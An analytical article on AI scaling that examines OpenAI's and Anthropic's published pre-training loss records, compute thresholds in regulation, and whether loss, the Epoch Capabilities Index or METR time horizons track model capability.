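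The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with steady progress in algorithms. If compute requirements had kept halving every eight months, algorithmic progress in the two years between GPT-4 and o3 should have helped a training run of constant size as much as using eight times the compute, but the loss fell by less than 0.01.

One explanation is that OpenAI used the gains to make its models cheaper. If a model matches GPT-4's loss with an eighth of the compute, its training recipe is eight times as efficient, but a chart of loss against date shows no progress. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people has good reason to build such a model. The other explanation is that OpenAI's pre-training had stalled. We would need to know each model's training compute to tell which is right, which is why Raschka would like the chart to plot loss against compute instead of date.

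### What a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is worth

Without those compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can complete the accounting. We can still convert the losses into effective compute, and this shows how much depends on the form of the law. Take the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to the 0.76 of GPT-6.2 Astra, and suppose that the loss above the floor falls as C^(−1/6), as in Liu and Gore's law. If the floor is E, the equivalent increase in compute is

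((0.91 − E)/(0.76 − E))^6

Nobody has published a floor for this code, so the floors in the table are assumptions. The last two columns apply the same formula to the rates that Cotra and Denain fitted to the record, 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. These columns start from losses of 0.91 and 0.88, roughly where the steeper line begins.

| Assumed floor | Fall from 0.91 to 0.76 | One year at the old rate | One year at the new rate |
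|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3× | 1.2× | 3.2× |
| 0.5 | 15× | 1.4× | 24× |
| 0.6 | 53× | 1.6× | 130× |

The same measured improvement is equivalent to anything from 3 to 53 times the compute, depending on the assumed floor for the loss, and a floor of 0.7 would make it about 1,800 times. This is because cutting the loss by 0.15 nats is a modest step if 0.91 nats are left to remove, but a very large one if only 0.31 are left. The floor must be below 0.732, the loss the unreleased model reached, but the record does little else to narrow it down.

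The figure of 3 is probably too low, because the exponent of 1/6 comes from a law with a floor. With an exponent of about 0.05, typical of laws without a floor, the same fall corresponds to a 37-fold increase in compute. The true exponent for OpenAI's code could differ from both.

The acceleration appears with all three floors, at 8 to 11 times the old rate in orders of magnitude of effective compute. Under a power law, steady growth in effective compute would instead make the yearly fall in nats shrink. So something changed in 2026, either in how OpenAI trained its models or in how well this text measures them.

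### Could the break be an artefact?

Soon after OpenAI published the chart, Ord suggested that its shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges the held-out set is small. A small sample makes each loss measurement less precise. But every model is tested on the same files, so an unusually easy or difficult set should affect neighboring models similarly. That alone would be unlikely to produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall.

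Mowshowitz mentions a more specific concern, that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a model's penalties on a piece of code add up to 910 nats. The loss is 0.91 if the old tokenizer cuts the code into 1,000 tokens and 0.958 if the new one cuts it into 950 longer tokens, although the model predicts the code equally well in both cases.

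Under this assumption, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be 0.86 in the old units. The chart would then hide a real improvement in 2024, so the decline before 2026 would be steeper than it looks and the later acceleration would be smaller. But a change made in 2024 can't explain a steep fall that began in 2026. A change in units could explain that fall only if OpenAI had switched again, to shorter tokens, without correcting for it.

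The same arithmetic makes comparisons of loss per token between laboratories misleading. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token without making the model any better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes removes the problem, as long as everyone measures the same text.

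Differences in training data distort the results more subtly. The test consists of code, and laboratories have put great effort into making their models better at code. Raschka cites the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pre-training. A model trained on more code would do better on this test even if its architecture and optimizer were unchanged. Newer models' training data also covers newer programming libraries. If OpenAI's held-out code uses those libraries, GPT-4 was at a disadvantage unrelated to how well it learns.

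The newer models do predict OpenAI's code better, but some of that improvement might vanish on a different kind of text. Measuring the same 13 models on novels or legal documents would show how much of the improvement is specific to code.

### Explaining the break

If the acceleration is real, it could come from more compute, better algorithms, better data or any combination of these. The sevenfold figure is also imprecise. METR's estimates range from about 4 to 10 times, depending on how the lines are fitted, and few models fall on the steep part. The sevenfold fit leaves out the unreleased model.

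In gw's account, OpenAI caught up after a long stall because compute, algorithms and data all improved together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's date is close to the February break. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time for another scale-up. gw calls this catch-up account the hypothesis to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

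Catching up on a backlog of unused ideas would also help explain why the break is less distinct in Anthropic's losses, which were measured on a different dataset. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes an update by METR on this point. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but it had kept declining in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, so Anthropic may have had no such backlog to apply all at once.

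The explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI mostly used up a backlog, the steep line should flatten once it runs out, but if OpenAI found better methods that it can keep improving, the line could stay steep for longer. A few more data points will help, as would knowing each model's compute and roughly how much code was in its training data. The best evidence would come from a few small models trained with the old and the new recipe, because comparing them requires no assumption about the floor.

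### Frontier models with less compute than expected

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. According to 机器之心's report, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases much less. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that, according to a later clarification, the figure includes RL as well as pre-training.

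This is low compared with a forecast based on compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute had then grown fourfold a year, the rate in the charts the industry uses to plan its data centers, a frontier model three years later would have used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a tenth of that, and they are far more capable than GPT-4.

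Estimates by well-informed outsiders were also too high. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov now suggests that the models had about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and were trained on the equivalent of 25,000 chips instead of 50,000.

However, Nesov points out that "most" allows for exceptions, so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting McCandlish. He guesses that the first version of Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and thinks that methods introduced since then reduce the compute needed by about a factor of three, so a new model would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. The disclosure therefore shows that a developer can advance the frontier with less compute than people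 assumed, but it doesn't show that the very best models need little compute.

Kaplan goes further, writing, according to 机器之心, that algorithmic progress has become the main source of capability growth, and that total training compute is therefore a much worse guide to a model's ability than its pre-training loss. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

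That would be a problem for rules that identify powerful models by their compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about two years and fall below a fixed threshold. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25. backslashN worries that the same trend would weaken international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a group with less hardware could catch up sooner.

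A forecast that uses training compute alone gets the slope right only if efficiency keeps improving at its past rate, and OpenAI's record suggests that this rate can change abruptly. Adding a constant rate of algorithmic progress doesn't fully solve the problem, because part of the historical rate came from growth in compute.

Compute can still matter even when each model uses little of it. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since laboratories use huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A better optimizer may cut the compute needed for the final run by two-thirds, but the laboratory may have found it only after thousands of test runs. Under the usual accounting, that gain is attributed entirely to algorithms. With half as many chips for experiments, the laboratory might have found the optimizer a year later, or not at all.

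## Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

A fall in loss from 0.91 nats to 0.76 matters only if the model also gets better at the tasks people use it for, such as fixing programs and answering questions. It usually does, but loss is an average over every token, and success often depends on only a few of them. The same drop in loss can therefore greatly improve performance on one task without improving it on another.

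### Ten steps in a row

Some tasks, as in the time-horizon example, succeed only if every step succeeds. If a task like this has ten equally hard steps and mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing it is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
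| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Scores on a test that gives credit only for finished tasks hardly change as accuracy per step rises from 50% to 70%, then rise sharply. Scores on a test that counts correct steps rise steadily. On longer tasks, the jump comes later and is sharper. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* gives the example of a 1,000-step task, which a model completes 36.8% of the time at 99.9% accuracy per step and about 90% of the time at 99.99%.

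This arithmetic was at the center of a dispute about "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which language models did little better than chance until they reached a certain size, then suddenly succeeded. This made the abilities hard to forecast from the scores of smaller models. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that all-or-nothing scoring had created much of the suddenness, and that performance often improved smoothly with size when the scoring gave partial credit.

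A better choice of score removes some of the jumps, but later work found others that remained. A jump caused by scoring can still matter in practice, since a program with one fatal bug is of little use. The cause matters a lot to forecasters, however, because if accuracy per step was rising all along, they could have predicted the jump.

The table also holds only if mistakes are independent. A commenter on the Interconnects essay pointed out that a 1% error rate could come from bad luck, from a few unusually hard steps, or from one missing skill that is needed repeatedly. Suppose a model gets 90% of all steps right. If its errors are random, it finishes 35% of ten-step tasks. If every task contains one step it can't do, it finishes none. If it gets every step right in nine out of ten tasks and every step wrong in the other, it finishes 90%. Average accuracy per step is the same in all three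 cases, and an average loss hides the same differences.

### How often test scores follow loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often loss predicts scores on actual tests. They went back to *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, the open study whose 104 models had given good forecasts of loss, and looked at its results on 46 tasks. In the best case, the score follows a simple equation such as

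score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

so that a straight line fits the results once the loss has been transformed.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) behaved this way. On some of the others, the score fell as the loss improved, which researchers call inverse scaling. On others, the score rose and then fell, or fell and then rose. Some results were too noisy to extrapolate, and some had no visible trend. The remaining tasks had "breakthroughs", where the score followed an S-shaped curve like the last column of the table above.

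The text used to measure the loss mattered too. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text reversed which training set looked better. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code, which lowers its models' loss on code without helping them much with everyday passages. OpenAI's loss record could have the same bias.

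Small changes in the tests also had large effects. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, one group's results showed a clean trend and the other's an irregular one. One of the groups had used fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in one study, but only because that study's models had such similar losses. Lourie and colleagues left out one task because its answer key was wrong.

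The 39% is not an estimate of how many abilities are predictable in frontier models, because the models in the original study were small and some tasks may have been too hard for most of them. Lourie and colleagues also allow that better techniques may make such forecasts reliable. But anyone predicting a particular ability from loss should first check that the two have moved together on that task.

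Loss is a much better guide to capability when the training data stay the same. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that models with equal loss had matching abilities if they were pre-trained on the same data, even when they differed in size, training settings, architecture and tokenizer. This fits the reversals that Lourie and colleagues found, which came from comparing models trained on different data. It also limits what a record like OpenAI's can prove, because a laboratory changes its data many times in four years.

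### Pachocki's case for loss

In November 2026 Pachocki argued that progress in AI is best understood as progress in compression. Prediction and compression are equivalent because we can use a good predictor to give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. Claude Shannon's 1948 work implies that a token the model gives probability p needs about log₂(1/p) bits. A token with probability 1/2 needs one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 needs ten.

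The average code length in bits is therefore the loss in nats divided by 0.693. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is 1.31 bits per token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 is 1.10. If the two models used the same tokens, a million tokens of OpenAI's code would compress to about 164 kilobytes with GPT-4 and 137 with GPT-6.2 Astra, as long as whoever decompressed the file had the same model.

A lower loss can reflect greater intelligence because text records the results of thinking. Suppose a document lists twelve monthly sales figures and then their total. A model that can add will give the correct total a high probability, while one that can't has to spread its probability over many numbers. Learning to add therefore lowers the loss. Other reasoning skills similarly help a model predict the last line of a proof or the fix that follows a bug report. However, learning the house style of OpenAI's programmers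 also lowers the loss, and we can't tell from the average loss how much of an improvement came from each kind of learning.

Pachocki's evidence is that new abilities arrived as the loss fell. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a Chinese news report on Pachocki's post, gives these levels:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
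| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning, which led to the o-series of reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | Further abilities that nobody has tests for |

OpenAI's staff watched on their internal messaging system as the model, at a loss of 0.76, solved one problem after another that researchers had been thinking about for years.

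Members of the GPT-4.5 team had already expressed a similar view. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on their remarks, quotes one as saying that lower test loss makes a model more intelligent in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, which weakens the evidence. In a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A falling loss curve always has some value when a new ability appears, so the table would look much the same whether the lower loss caused the abilities or merely accompanied them. GPT-6.2 Astra also had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4, so its mathematical results could depend on that training as well as on the lower loss.

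Even the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is hard to test, because it doesn't specify an ability. A proper test would need a task that current models fail, the loss at which a model should succeed, and a limit on how much RL and reasoning the model may use. Yudkowsky's objection is compatible with lower loss generally bringing more ability, but it means a laboratory can't tell from the chart what its next model will be able to do.

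Pachocki acknowledges several limits, according to 杨. Laboratories measure loss on different data, and loss doesn't correspond directly to any real-world task. Reasoning step by step can greatly improve a model's results without lowering its loss. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real text, and near that floor a tiny drop in loss could bring a huge gain in intelligence. This makes the thesis harder to refute, since almost any gain in ability is compatible with almost any drop in loss.

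### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers need a separate measure of ability to test whether loss tracks it. A single benchmark is useful only for a limited time, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks to compare around 200 models, including models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method.

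The method comes from educational testing. Each model has one number for its capability, which is its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (ECI − difficulty)))

A model whose ECI equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. Going from an ECI of 140 to 150 should raise a model's score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

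Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the published scores. It uses no information about compute or release dates. Because the raw scale is arbitrary, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models are meaningful, so a model at 150 isn't "15% more capable" than one at 130.

Ho and colleagues admit that reducing ability to one number is a simplification, since one model may be better at mathematics and another at writing. The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can train for particular tests, and scores can depend on how testers run the model.

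### Kaplan's reply

In December 2026 Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, answered Pachocki by setting losses beside capability scores. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Epoch AI*, a web page of notes on the organization, explains that this version adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The losses of the OpenAI models are those that OpenAI had published, and 机器之心 reports the scores:

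| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Pachocki had proposed that laboratories agree not to go below certain losses until their safety methods improve. A limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

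Kaplan attributes the difference to large-scale RL, which comes after the stage the loss describes. The gain doesn't seem to be specific to Anthropic's tests, because Epoch AI gives o1 and o3 similar public scores, 142.7 and 147.1. On the public index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have gained 6.

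Anthropic's own models give the same picture:

| Anthropic model | Loss on Anthropic's data | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

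Scores rose by more than 10 points across the three Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025, with no change in loss. Over the whole table, though, models with lower loss mostly score higher, and the internal model with the lowest loss is also the most capable. The loss of Anthropic's models fell slowly from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, then faster in 2026.

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 therefore doesn't show that it predicted text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761. If a token of code averages four characters, for example, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token is 0.23 per character. Comparing percentage changes would also be misleading, because the two datasets probably have different lowest achievable losses.

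### A lower bound but not an upper one

Kaplan says that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A low loss means that the model has learned a lot from its data, and even modest further training can bring out much of what it learned. GPT-4.5, for example, scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o without the heavy RL that went into o1 and o3. A model with a high loss can still be capable, because RL or longer reasoning may add abilities that the loss doesn't reflect.

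Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example of why a capable model's loss has no upper bound. A model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z has infinite loss on text where those tokens occur, but it could still be brilliant at everything that doesn't need a Z.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that developers could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training or by training partly on a different objective. In experiments by Tissue and colleagues, lowering the learning rate to zero reduced the loss by about 0.08 nats. Those were small models trained on different text, but the effect was about half as large as the fall in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers don't pay for a low pre-training loss, so raising it this way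 would do a company little harm.

Kaplan's qualifier "tends to" matters because a lower loss does not always mean a more capable model. Springer and colleagues found that more pre-training improved the base OLMo-1B model but made it worse after instruction tuning. Loss also reflects only the text it is measured on, so a model that predicts code very well may know little medicine.

The same drop in loss also doesn't always bring the same gain in ability. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the score rose by 3.6 points for every 0.01 nats that the loss fell. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by only 1.9 points, even though OpenAI had another year and a half to improve its RL. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but 机器之心 reports a similar finding by METR, that the rise in OpenAI's ECI scores did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as the fall in its loss did.

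### How fast do models improve at a fixed loss?

Kaplan's examples prove that models can improve a lot without a lower loss, but a few chosen examples can't show how much of the usual progress happens this way. In November 2026, Ivanov estimated that share for open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so outsiders can measure the loss of every model on the same text.

The sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model, the version that exists before RL, and adjusted it for differences between tokenizers. The test texts came from nine datasets of web pages, code and miscellaneous writing, all published after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized them. Ivanov then fitted a linear equation:

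ECI = constant − k × loss + r × release date in years

The coefficient r, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was an estimated 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The equation explained 90% of the variation in the scores. Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast as overall progress (95% interval 35% to 75%).

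By this estimate, loss captures some of a model's capability but not all of it. Models improve more slowly at a fixed loss than they do in general, so loss is relevant. But r would be zero if loss captured everything, and even the bottom of its interval is far from that. Using only web text, only code or only the miscellaneous texts hardly changed the result, which somewhat supports OpenAI's choice to measure loss on code.

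Nineteen models is a small sample for separating the effect of loss from that of release date, since newer models tend to have lower losses. The wide range of model sizes helps, because a small recent model can have the same loss as a large older one. When Ivanov used only one company's models, the percentage changed more, though it stayed within the error bars. DeepSeek V4 Pro is missing from the sample because it was too large for the available computer.

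The sources of the 6.9-point yearly gain are also unclear. It includes the effect of anything that improved over time without lowering the loss, such as RL, longer reasoning and training on the outputs of stronger models. It could also include training for the tests, which Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more than others. If these developers all did this to the same extent every year, it would raise every score without changing the yearly gain. But if they did more of it each year, part of the gain would not be real progress.

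Ivanov cautions that the percentage may not hold for the closed models of the leading laboratories. OpenAI's early results with RL suggest that it can be much higher for a while, since the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 took less than a year. All of Ivanov's models were already reasoning models, so the sample misses the jump that came with the first ones. A limit on loss would also lead developers to put more effort into RL and other methods that the limit didn't cover, which would probably speed up the gain at a fixed loss. Ivanov therefore treats a halving of progress as the most that such a limit could achieve, if the result carries over at all.

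### Where each measure works

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree mainly about whether to base a limit on loss, and less about what loss measures. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, and Pachocki concedes that it leaves out the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. A laboratory that plans to give its next model the same RL as its last can use the base model's loss as an early sign of how capable the finished model will be. Published losses are almost useless for comparing finished models from different companies, so test results are a better guide.

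But benchmark scores near the top of the scale barely distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, so Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. As models improve, researchers have to keep writing harder tests to compare those at the frontier. Loss doesn't have this problem, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan accepts this advantage and proposes keeping loss as an early warning, alongside an index such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

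## What is the relationship between compute and intelligence?

Compute can be measured in FLOP, but intelligence has no comparable unit. Loss, benchmark scores and the length of task a model can finish usually rank two models in the same order, but they don't measure the gap between them in a common unit. A student who scores 90% on an exam probably knows more than one who scores 45%, but not twice as much. The shape of a curve plotting intelligence against compute depends on the size of the gaps between models, so people can look at the same models and disagree about whether returns to compute are large or small.

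### One set of models, two curves

Suppose every tenfold rise in compute adds one point to a test score, and every point quadruples the length of the tasks a model can finish.

| Compute | Score | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 | 15 minutes |
| 10× | 11 | 1 hour |
| 100× | 12 | 4 hours |
| 1,000× | 13 | 16 hours |
| 10,000× | 14 | 64 hours |

The score grows with the logarithm of compute, gaining one point with each tenfold increase. The first extra point takes 9 more units of compute and the fourth takes 9,000, so progress can be described as slowing. Task length quadruples with each tenfold increase, which means it grows as a power of compute, C^0.6, because 4 is about 10^0.6. The first tenfold increase adds 45 minutes and the last adds 48 hours, so the same progress can also correctly be described as accelerating.

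Task length still grows more slowly than compute here, because the exponent, 0.6, is less than 1. If each point multiplied task length by 20 instead of 4, task length would grow faster than compute, even though the scores would be the same.

Real data look much like this example. In the paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues plotted their capability score against the logarithm of training compute within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units, or about 9 points on the rescaled ECI. Each additional unit corresponded to a time horizon roughly 40 times longer. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. These figures imply that ten times the compute makes the horizon 4.2 times longer, so the horizon grows as about C^0.62.

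### What a point on the ECI means

The ECI assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows a logistic curve as its ability rises. On that curve, raising the score from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in ability as raising it from 73% to 88%, 88% to 95%, or 95% to 98%.

Other S-shaped curves space these scores differently. With the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, the last of the four steps is about 30% smaller than the first. With the Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly, the last step is about 12 times larger than the first.

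Overlapping benchmarks reduce the error from choosing the wrong curve, because a model that scores 98% on an easy test may score 50% on a harder one, where the possible curves differ less. But this helps only if all the benchmarks have curves of the same shape, and there is no strong reason to expect that. Without this assumption, the scores can rank models but can't determine the size of the gaps between them. A straight line on an ECI chart is therefore partly a result of assuming a logistic curve.

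### What an hour means

METR's time horizon measures ability in hours rather than abstract points. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explains that the team wanted a vertical axis that could cover many years of progress, which no single benchmark can.

METR times people who have the relevant expertise, so its measure doesn't account for how rare that expertise is. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation might take about the same time for people who know how, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR left rarity out deliberately because it wanted to measure a particular weakness: models could already answer questions that most people can't, yet they failed at mundane jobs with many steps.

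An hour is a real unit with a true zero, but it measures the length of a task, not the ability of a model. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 50 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. If ability were proportional to hours, this one update would have added more ability than all previous AI research combined. On a logarithmic scale, the update is only 1.3 doublings, which seems more sensible, but this scale assumes that every doubling is an equal increase in ability.

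In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI models from the models' successes and failures. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

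They also plotted the models' estimated abilities directly. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's time horizons, and were closer to them than the corrected horizons were. So METR's chart may track the models' ability more accurately than it tracks their time horizons in hours.

The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that reasonable fitting methods give Opus 4.6 horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved the point of 50% success to longer tasks.

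The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it nearly saturated. Even if METR adds longer tasks, difficulty may not keep rising with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete them.

### Ord's case for steeply diminishing returns

Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling laws are evidence of poor but predictable returns. He defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. In the 2020 laws, accuracy grows as about C^0.05, where C is compute, so the compute required grows as about the 20th power of accuracy. Doubling accuracy therefore takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Ord writes that such powers are rarely higher than 3 in computer science, and that a problem would rarely count as tractable if the compute it required grew as the 20th power.

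In his view, better algorithms don't change this conclusion. Even if they cut the required compute to a third every year, the amount needed would still grow as the 20th power. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and in most areas of life we would expect a clear improvement from using 70 times the resources.

The weak point is the choice of unit. Under the 2022 law, Chinchilla's loss was 1.94 and no model can go below 1.69, so accuracy in Ord's sense on that text can never be more than 15% higher than Chinchilla's. If this accuracy were a measure of intelligence, no later model could be more than 15% more intelligent than Chinchilla, which is hard to believe.

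Ord's conclusion is more limited. He accepts that practical and financial returns may grow much faster than the technical measures, and says this could explain why a few companies invest as much as they can.

His argument also works without the loss. If ten times the compute makes the horizon 4.2 times longer, each hour of horizon takes 2.4 times as much compute as before. Value per unit of compute then falls if a model's value is proportional to its horizon, but rises if value grows faster than about the 1.6th power of the horizon. Value could grow that fast, because a model that finishes a week's project alone saves someone the trouble of dividing it into daily tasks and checking each one, but nobody has measured the exponent.

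### Small gains in prediction, large gains in use

The opposing view is that a small improvement in prediction can make a large practical difference. In the earlier time-horizon example, halving the failure rate per subtask doubled the number of subtasks a model could complete.

This arithmetic is correct but explains only part of what happened. If failures per step fell in proportion to the loss above the floor, ten times the compute would reduce them by about 30% and make the horizon only 1.4 times longer. A horizon 4.2 times longer requires 76% fewer failures per step. So if long tasks are chains of steps, the mistakes that ruin them must decline much faster than the average prediction error does. That is possible because most of a program's tokens are routine, while a few decisions can determine whether it works.

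Some apparent leaps in ability come from how it is measured. METR's 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder than its 2-minute tasks, so a slightly better model can gain a much longer time horizon in that range.

Other leaps depend on things outside the model. A company may have no use for a program that gets 10% of its invoices wrong, but may replace a department with one that gets 1% wrong. The error rate at which the program becomes worth using depends on the cost of mistakes and the wages of the people doing the work. On this view, we should expect large practical gains, but we can't predict how much compute they will take.

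### Does the recipe decide what compute buys?

A more sceptical position is that there is no stable relationship at all, because data and training methods determine what compute buys. Epoch AI has published compute estimates alongside METR-style horizons for several models:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2.2 minutes |
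| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 5.2 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 110 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 54 minutes |

Kimi K2 Thinking used about 1.4 times as much compute as Qwen2-72B and has a horizon 24 times longer. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as Kimi, but its horizon is only twice as long. The compute figures for Kimi and Grok include guesses about how much RL training they had, but no plausible correction would put all four models on one curve.

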